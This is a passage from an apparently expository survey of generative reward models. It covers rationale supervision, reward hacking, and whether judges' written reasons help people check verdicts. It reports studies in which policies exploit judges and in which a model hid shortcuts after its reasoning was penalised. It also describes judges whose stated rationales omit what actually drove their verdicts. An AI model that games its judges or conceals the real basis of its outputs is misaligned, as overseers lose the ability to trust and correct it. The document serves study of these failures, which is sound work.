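All these measures compare one text with another, and none tests whether the reward model chose an answer for the reasons it states. A model that always picks the longer answer could still earn extra reward by writing the objections that experts usually make.

Wang and colleagues found a visible form of this problem. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model's verdict contradicted its own rationale in 7.8% of cases. The rate was 16.5% when they added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, with 80% of the weight on the reasons. In these contradictory cases, something other than the stated reasons must have determined the verdict. Yet the version with added rewards was slightly more accurate than the multiplied one, averaging 85.5% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench against 84.6%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it.

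Multiplying the rewards reduced contradictions to 0.9%. Wang and colleagues consider multiplication essential for keeping the reasoning consistent with the verdict, and it does make good reasons and right verdicts occur together more often. Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs and its reasons have an average precision of 0.4. If precision is unrelated to whether the verdict is right, the average reward is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If precision averages 0.5 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

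But good reasons and correct verdicts can occur together without one causing the other. Some pairs of answers are easier to judge, so a model may identify the better answer at once and also easily list the other's faults.

Training on reasons could even make hidden influences harder to find. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

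The parallel with reward models is imperfect. Google's run penalised a policy for admitting something, while rationale supervision rewards a judge for making particular points. A reward model could make all those points and still disclose that formatting influenced its judgement, since average precision does not penalise an extra reason at the end of the list and EnGRICH does not penalise additional true statements. However, average precision rewards putting human reasons first, and training gives the model no incentive to mention reasons that earn no credit. None of the three studies tested whether rationale supervision makes reward models less likely to acknowledge a planted cue.

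### Why human-like reasons may help anyway

Supporters of rationale supervision can reply that its purpose is to train better reward models, which it may do even if the reasons are not faithful. A list of faults shows the model what to look for in an answer, which a label marking the better of two answers does not. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, for instance, the 14-billion-parameter model of Wang and colleagues scored 55.8% after outcome supervision and 66.9% after rationale supervision.

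The policy results may also be weak evidence that the reasons are partly faithful. In ordinary RLHF, a policy learns from the reward and not from the rationale, so poor reasons can harm it only if they accompany poor verdicts on the policy's own answers. Lai and colleagues argue that they do, because a judge that relies on bullet points can be right on benchmark pairs and still reward a policy for adding bullet points everywhere. This explanation assumes that the bullet points a judge cites do influence its verdict. But a more capable reward model might write better reasons and also give better verdicts without the reasons affecting the verdicts.

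The value of rationale supervision therefore depends on how the developer uses the rationales. Matching human reasons more closely is a reasonable target if the rationales serve only to improve verdicts. Training on them is riskier if the developer also wants to read them for signs of bias, because a biased model can earn the same reward as an unbiased one by writing the same human reasons. Developers could still tell the two models apart by testing them with planted cues that were not used in training.

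## What happens when language models are trained on these rewards

The answers in a benchmark are fixed, but during training the policy generates its own, and these shift toward whatever raises its reward. A reward model error that barely affects benchmark accuracy can therefore come to affect most of the policy's answers. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one kind of bad answer, which the policy at first produces once in 1,000 attempts. On a benchmark with the same mix of answers, this flaw would lower accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. During training, however, GRPO would make these answers more probable because each scores higher than the others in its group. If their share doubled every 50 steps, they would make up more than half of the policy's answers after 450 steps.

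Policies can exploit a judge more often even when it is more accurate on fixed examples. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies on hard problems with two related judges. The policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

### A stronger judge as the standard

The training reward cannot reveal this problem, because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error. Asking people to rate the policy's answers throughout training would be slow and expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaces the human annotators with a "gold-standard" reward model. The gold model labels the preference data, a second reward model (the proxy) learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the proxy's scores. The gold model then scores the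 policy's answers too. Researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. This imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023).

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rises and then falls. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point, the curve is

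gold score = d · (α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score grows at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors reverse that growth. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5, falls to 0.8 when d is 10, and turns negative beyond 12.2, where the policy is worse than before training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimization" for the stretch after the peak, where more proxy reward means less true reward.

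In current work, the usual warning sign is a growing gap between two judges' scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family to grade the policy's answers every 20 steps. If one judge is always a point too generous, the gap shifts by a point throughout training, so its growth is still a useful signal. But the method can miss an error that both judges make, because if the policy exploits it, their scores rise together and the gap stays small.

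### Judges with and without reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the gold-judge experiment on generative reward models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its judgments to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to act as judges.

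The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning along with its score, and then went through GRPO with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that is off by one point gets a reward of 0.99, and one that is off by five gets 0.69. In practice, this second stage mainly taught the judges to finish in the right format, with malformed judgments falling from 5–10% to under 1%.

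Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge gave all of them much lower scores. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. A Kullback–Leibler penalty, which Liu and colleagues tried at four strengths on the Llama policy, did not prevent the decline either. Gao and colleagues had likewise found no measurable benefit from the penalty.

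Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned close to the maximum score from their own judges, but their scores from the gold judge kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Reasoning alone was not enough. The gold scores eventually fell with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, and an ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had not been trained as a judge produced only small gains.

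### What made the difference

The follow-up tests varied what the judges were trained on. Agreement with the gold judge is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
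| 4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

Agreement predicted training results poorly. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while one that scored almost four points lower succeeded by the gold judge's standard. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement but had opposite results.

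The gold judge wrote the criteria in the second row, with a separate set for each prompt. These criteria raised the agreement of an untrained Qwen3-14B from 41.7 to 60.9, but they raised the trained judge's agreement by only two points and did not stop the reward hacking. Written criteria can evidently make a judge better at scoring fixed answers without making its scores safe to use as a training reward.

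Judges that reasoned at greater length trained better policies. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge reason at three levels of effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of results. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. The judge with the shortest reasoning led to the worst reward hacking. The middle judge trained better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were still worse than those trained with the longest reasoning. The longer texts also gave the judges more of the gold judge's thinking to copy, so the benefit may not come from length itself.

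Because the judges trained by GRPO alone failed, Liu and colleagues suggest that supervising the reasoning, and not just the score, can be critical. Such supervision would be hard to get from human labels, which never come with close to a thousand tokens of reasoning per judgment.

### The gold judge was wrong too

Liu and colleagues found that the best-scoring policy had learned to write answers that earned high scores from judges without doing the task, a pattern they saw consistently in more than 100 answers. The gold judge's prompt already included a warning against answers written to win high scores, and several attempts to strengthen the warning did not help.

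GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the judge for Arena-Hard v2. It gave the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 89.6% in creative writing, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and behind only OpenAI's o3. The policy scored 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, came second to o3 in both categories, with 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, and it too relied on misleading the judge. The advantage of rationale supervision in creative writing was measured on the same benchmark, so it would be worth having people check it.

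The gold scores may have risen because the reasoning judges learned the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning. A policy that exploited an error in the small judge would then have exploited it in the gold judge too, raising both scores. The non-reasoning judges, and those trained by GRPO alone, would have had more errors of their own, which the gold judge could detect. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results. If it is right, reasoning judges trained this way imitate gpt-oss-120b more closely, but the experiment does not show whether they train better policies.

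### Reading the judges' rationales

People discovered the failure by reading the policy's answers. During a full training run, a reasoning judge wrote rationales for more than a million answers, but Liu and colleagues do not report reading these rationales systematically. They print two rationales from other judges, one from gpt-oss-120b and one from GPT-4.1. In both, the judge treats the policy's framing as true and reasons sensibly from it. gpt-oss-120b even checks the answer for adversarial content, finds none, and gives it a 9.

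Both of these rationales start from a premise that the user's prompt does not support, so a reader could find the mistake by comparing them with the prompt. A reader who saw only the rationales would probably be reassured. The rationales may well be faithful, in that the false premise did produce the verdict, but they still mislead a reader who does not check the premise. Two examples are too few to show how often such a check would work.

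Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues made much more use of judges' explanations in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. They used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in the earlier experiment). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the marks.

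At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, was more reliable here than in Liu and colleagues' study, perhaps because it answered narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving one overall score. However, the policies and prompts also differed between the two studies.

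GPT-5.4 then read the explanations for 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and described what had gone wrong. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

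Written reasons are useful here because a developer who knows that judges mishandle compound criteria can split those criteria up. However, the panel's disagreement had already located the errors, and the explanations only helped to sort them. The sorting also assumes that the explanations are accurate. If a judge gave credit for an answer's length without mentioning it, as the planted-cue experiments suggest might happen, the error would end up in the wrong category.

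Another failure would not have shown up in any single explanation. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding faults. A judge could therefore explain every mark correctly while the total rewarded long, less accurate answers. The panel consists of language models, which can share errors, so human ratings would make this result more reliable.

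Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require explanations or a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to the same answers when the criteria were removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward was still rising.

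### How soon a policy finds a bias

In real training, nobody knows in advance which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias. Their reward was a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a small Qwen3 policy with each of the four bonuses on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

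In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and generally sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers at the start of training, presumably because the policy was already learning to write more such answers. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that a bias is easiest to exploit when it most resembles a reasonable standard for judging answers.

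A bonus for self-praise clearly lowered scores on the trained tasks, but the damage did not always show on other tests. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the policy scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without the bonus and 36.1% after training with it. In the instruction-following runs, the bonus lowered the instruction-following score from 31.7% to 23.7%. Yet the same policy scored 10.5% on Arena-Hard, slightly more than the 8.5% of the policy trained without the bonus.

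Wang and colleagues also built an agent to search training logs for the start of reward hacking. Each log entry contains the training step, prompt, answer and score, but not the judge's reasons. The automated search therefore depends on the policy's answers, as does the manual search by Liu and colleagues.

### Doubts that spread to a whole category

A judge can also damage a policy without rewarding anything bad. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to train models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" received 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

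Lenient judges accepted many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance made them stricter. One strict judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted an answer only if it gave the answer more than a 98% chance of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance. The Llama policy correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the 187 other capitals of former states that it could name before. It had not forgotten them, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

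To confirm the cause, they copied the verdicts of a more lenient version of the judge and changed only those for the twelve capitals. The policy refused to answer for 5% of the unseen former capitals when all twelve were accepted, and for 90% when all twelve were rejected. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges did not solve it, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

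These judges gave only probabilities, but written reasons might not have helped much. A rationale for rejecting "Rome" would explain only one verdict, while the policy learned from a pattern across a dozen. With strict judges, Llama also refused 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Even a developer who understood exactly why the judge gave each verdict could not have predicted the policy's behaviour from those reasons.

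### The same problem without training

Developers can overoptimize for a judge without changing a model's weights. In an experiment described in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), researchers optimized a model's harness (the instructions and software that direct it) to produce hypotheses that a judge would rate highly. The judge's average rating rose from 6.63 to 8.75, while the share of true hypotheses fell from 40% to 3%, no better than picking claims at random.

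*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that the same could happen across a whole field, using systems that retrieve documents as its example. Researchers first confirm that a judge agrees with people about the existing systems. Developers then build signals from language-model judges into new systems because this improves them, and the judge begins to give higher scores to systems that more closely match its own opinions. The original check no longer applies to the systems in use, but the leaderboard shows no sign of a problem.

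## Whether explanations help people check verdicts

Even an unfaithful rationale could be useful if it helped a person notice that a verdict was wrong. A direct test would show some people a reward model's verdicts alone and others the verdicts with rationales, then compare how many wrong verdicts each group caught, how long they took and how much they trusted the model. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a trained generative reward model. The closest experiments tested critiques of summaries and code, a fact-checking model, and explanations of exam answers.

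### Critiques that help people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight model-written critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. Labellers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, and took about as long either way. The assisted labellers also seem to have stayed careful, since the writers judged 71% of their criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labellers.

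Most reward models decide which of two answers is better, which is a different task from looking for flaws. Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people make this choice, treating the combined choice of five people as correct. Critiques written by people made a single labeller's choices significantly more accurate, but the gain from model-written critiques was small enough to be noise. They dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. The model was weak by current standards, so the result may not hold today, but of the study's tests, this one is the closest to checking a reward model's verdict.

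McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did similar work on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed it, typically for about 50 minutes. CriticGPT, a model trained with RLHF to write critiques, caught substantially more bugs than the reviewers did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone, though not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They mainly helped by deleting CriticGPT's mistakes. The joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted contractors, so the contractors did not remove all the invented bugs.

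CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another contractor read the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison makes the critiques look more useful than they are, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of all the answers, for example, contractors would have confirmed serious problems in 6% of the total, the same as without critiques, but they would have read only a quarter as many answers.

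By late 2025, OpenAI was using a more capable reviewer in everyday work, one that could search a whole codebase and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Engineers evidently found many comments worth acting on, although an author can also act on a mistaken comment, and the figure says nothing about missed bugs. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of showing someone a comment as

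P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average, but one with a 10% chance loses 8 (6 − 5 − 9 = −8). They therefore accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They make the opposite trade in the automated checks they use as a reward in training, because a false alarm there takes up nobody's time. They conclude that a single model should not do both jobs. If they are right, the rationales that make a reward model effective in training may not be the ones that help a person most.

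### Reasons that also defend wrong verdicts

The closest experiment to the missing test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check single sentences from Gemini's answers. The model searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Its final verdict is the most common one across 50 samples, and its confidence is the share of samples that agree with that verdict. It works much like a generative reward model with voting, except that it judges only factual accuracy.

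Ten groups of about 72 people rated sentences on which the model was unsure, with each group seeing a different part of its output. On the 280 least certain sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and unassisted people 69.3%. When the model was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate, compared with 71% for unassisted people. But when the model was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted people, which cancelled the gain. The only format that significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%, showed the search results and quotations without any reasoning or verdict.

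When the model was wrong, people who saw only its verdict were not significantly less accurate than unassisted people. Adding reasons may therefore have made wrong verdicts more convincing, although a significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. The cases were also unusually hard, and people judged them better than the model did. Following the model would cause fewer errors where it is usually right.

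Practice made the reasons less useful. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The evidence no longer helped people on the uncertain sentences, and the full output, including the confidence score, made them less accurate than they were without help. This result is a concern for developers who hire experienced reviewers to check a reward model.

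Other experiments have found the same over-reliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in a preregistered experiment with 308 people that explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), by contrast, explanations raised 20 volunteers' accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25% on 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something. But average gains like these depend on how often the explanations are right.

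Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made half of the answers wrong. Their 125 participants, who had finished high school, judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw one kind of explanation:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
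|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't clearly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 13 points could be chance. These include the increase in wrong answers accepted after a one-sided argument and the 7-point improvement from hearing both sides, the approach they recommend. Jain and colleagues tested a similar approach, showing people two full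 outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, and found that it neither helped nor harmed them.

Readers' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them check an answer. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5%. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly, no better than the 67% they judged correctly when they found it unhelpful. A survey in which developers say they like a reward model's rationales would therefore be weak evidence that the rationales help them catch errors.

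How well people catch mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read a model's reasoning about moral questions, some of it with errors. They noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found an error. The judges that followed date labels without mentioning them made an error of omission, so people reading rationales may miss hidden biases like this one.

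Explanations might still help a developer predict what a reward model will favour next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked people to predict a model's answer to a follow-up question before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanation helped most when it stated a specific criterion that the model then applied. It helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not covered, and a persuasive explanation could mislead people. A rationale such as "the answer exceeds the 100-character limit" should therefore be more useful for prediction than one such as "the answer is clear and engaging".

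### A weaker model in place of a human reader

Experiments with people are slow, so some developers use a language model as a substitute reader. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a model that checks whether a document supports a claim. It writes out its reasoning, then a separate explanation for the user, and finally a verdict. In reinforcement learning, it earns one point for the right verdict and one for the correct format. It earns a third if an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters reaches the right verdict after reading the document, the claim and the explanation.

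Without this reward, GPT-4.1's average rating of the explanations fell from 90.4 to 84.7 out of 100, and the accuracy score for FaithLens's verdicts fell slightly, from 86.4 to 85.7. People compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's and found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. But neither evaluation tested whether a reader would notice a wrong verdict, because GPT-4.1 rated only explanations of correct verdicts, and the people rated readability, helpfulness and informativeness.

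An explanation can pass the weaker-model test without being faithful. A reward model that always picks the longer answer could pass by pointing out a wrong date in the shorter one, without mentioning length. An explanation can also pass by revealing the verdict. *READER* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text. A simple classifier could predict the detector's verdicts from its explanations, even after the researchers removed the words "AI" and "human" from them. Llama is also given the document and the claim, so it will sometimes be right regardless of the explanation.

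A faithful explanation can also fail the test. If FaithLens misreads the document, reaches the wrong verdict and explains exactly why, Llama will probably make the same mistake and the explanation will get no point. The test compares Llama's verdict with the correct label, not with FaithLens's own verdict, so an explanation that leads Llama to the right verdict gets a point even if FaithLens gave the opposite one. The test usefully measures whether a text contains enough information to reach the right verdict. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* distinguishes this from whether the reasoning influenced the model's answer.

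### More rationales than people can read

One of Liu and colleagues' full training runs produces a million or more rationales. Reading them all at one a minute would take one person at least eight years of full-time work.

A small random sample of rationales can reveal common problems but often misses rare ones. If one rationale in 1,000 rewards a particular kind of bad answer, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. If the policy exploited this problem and the share of such rationales doubled every 50 steps, as in the earlier example, it would reach 1.6% after 200 steps, and a new sample of 200 would have a 96% chance of including one. If a reader recognised the problem only half the time, the chance of catching it would fall to 80%. Reading small samples throughout training is therefore better than reading one large sample at the start.

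Developers can also choose what people read. Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which 62% or fewer of the model's samples agreed, about 15% of the total. With the evidence on display and several people voting on each sentence, this raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%. This approach cannot correct errors that the model makes confidently. Their figures imply that more than half of the model's errors (about 125 of 236) were in the 85% of sentences that nobody read. A consistent bias in a reward model would be especially likely to go uncorrected, because the model's samples would agree.

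Another option is to read only what a judge has flagged. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judges' critiques of AI agents' work, saved its annotators' time by showing them only runs in which a judge had reported an error. Checking only these runs can show how many of the reported errors are real, but not how many errors the judges missed.

Language models can read everything, but they make mistakes. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared two human annotators with models that looked for reward hacking or for text openly describing it. The models agreed with the annotators in 88% of comparisons, while the annotators agreed with each other in 93%. The models found 86% of the cases that people had marked, and people confirmed 91% of the cases that the models reported.

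Those figures come from a sample in which about half the cases were positive, and they imply that the models wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. In a million rationales of which 1% were bad, the same error rates would produce 8,600 correct reports and about 99,000 false alarms, so only 8% of the reports would be correct. People would have nine tenths less to read, but that would still be far too much, so they would have to sample the reports as well.

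Automated readers could also check the quality of rationales. *Judging the Justification* (2026) trains generative reward models using an automatic assessment of whether each rationale is valid and consistent with its verdict, without comparing it to a human explanation. But this would not reveal a bias that the rationales omit, such as one towards long answers. Developers could better detect such a bias by checking whether verdicts correlate with answer length across the whole training run, which doesn't require rationales.

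## Explaining reward models that give only a score

Chen and colleagues call scalar reward models opaque because they give no reasoning. Whether generative models are more transparent depends partly on what people can learn about scalar models in other ways. A scalar model takes little computation to run and gives the same answer the same score every time, so researchers can test it on hundreds of thousands of answers. If the model is open, they can also inspect its internal calculations.

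### Separate scores for separate qualities

A developer can replace the single score with several. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which rates an answer on 19 qualities and combines the ratings using visible weights. The qualities include honesty, verbosity and safety, according to *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), which uses ArmoRM in its experiments. A small extra network sets the weights for each prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about explosives than in a request for a poem.

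Suppose answer A gets 0.9 for honesty and 0.4 for helpfulness, while answer B gets 0.6 and 0.9. A wins by 0.75 to 0.69 if honesty has a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, but B wins by 0.75 to 0.65 if the weights are equal. A developer can see which quality decided the result and can change the weights.

This breakdown is accurate because the model computes its score that way. But nothing explains the 19 ratings themselves, and a high rating for honesty could come from a confident tone. All 19 ratings also depend on the features that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model had already learned, because ArmoRM keeps that model unchanged and adds one trained layer on top. Even with this breakdown, ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, which was good accuracy by 2024 standards.

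### The words a model rates highest and lowest

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten scalar reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

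Of two models from the same developer, one scored "LOVE" highest and the other "freedom". The model that favoured "freedom" gave its second-lowest score to "homosexuals", just above a fragment of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that such groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. In most of the ten models, common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are more common. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the same exhaustive search to study biases that come from the base model.

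The same search would take far more computation with a generative reward model. At 1,000 tokens per rationale, the model would have to write 128 million tokens to judge 128,000 answers, and if it gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10, nearly all the answers would be tied with thousands of others. Even for score-only models, the search is of limited use because policies rarely write one-word answers, and a ranking of words shows what a model favours but not why. Exhaustive search is also impractical for longer answers, since there are about 16 billion possible pairs of Llama 3 tokens.

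### Reading the calculation inside the model

The last step of a scalar reward model is simple enough to write down:

r = w · h + b

Here h is a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and answer, w is a fixed list of weights, and b is a constant. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this formula to divide a score exactly among the model's components. For one pair of answers, the last layer of a Skywork model contributed 5.6 points to the difference between the two scores, more than any other component.

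But across Nadaf's six tests on two models, the components that contributed most to the score were not the ones whose replacement changed it most. When Nadaf replaced a late component's output for the better answer with its output for the worse one, the score hardly changed, while the same swap in the first layer changed it by 30 points. Six tests are few, and the first-layer result is weak evidence about preferences, since every later layer depends on the first and disrupting it would change almost any score. Even so, an exact breakdown of a score can evidently fail to identify its causes.

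The numbers in h have no obvious meaning, so some researchers translate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites h as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or language models can then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a small number of features. Unlike ArmoRM, it needs no separate ratings for each quality. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features and tests them by using them to poison or clean a reward model's training data. The lists of features may be incomplete, as Riggs and Brinkmann acknowledge about their own early attempt in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

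Access to the internals also lets developers repair a model, though someone has to name the bias first. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five strong reward models. They could reduce some biases with a simple linear change to the internals, but not others. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only w to weaken or strengthen the model's response to named attributes.

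For language models in general, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic finds translating internal activity into text tractable, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If judges built on such models can also decide without writing out their reasoning, their rationales may become less informative as the judges improve.

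### Changing an answer and scoring it again

An edit test needs no access to the reward model's internals. A researcher edits one feature of an answer, keeps the rest the same as far as possible, and checks whether the score changes. Planted labels work in a similar way, but an edit test can examine features of the answers themselves, such as length and tone.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search for features to test. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that the reward model might favour. Other language models then rewrite answers with and without each feature. The search keeps and varies the features that the reward model favours but Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of a human judge, disfavours.

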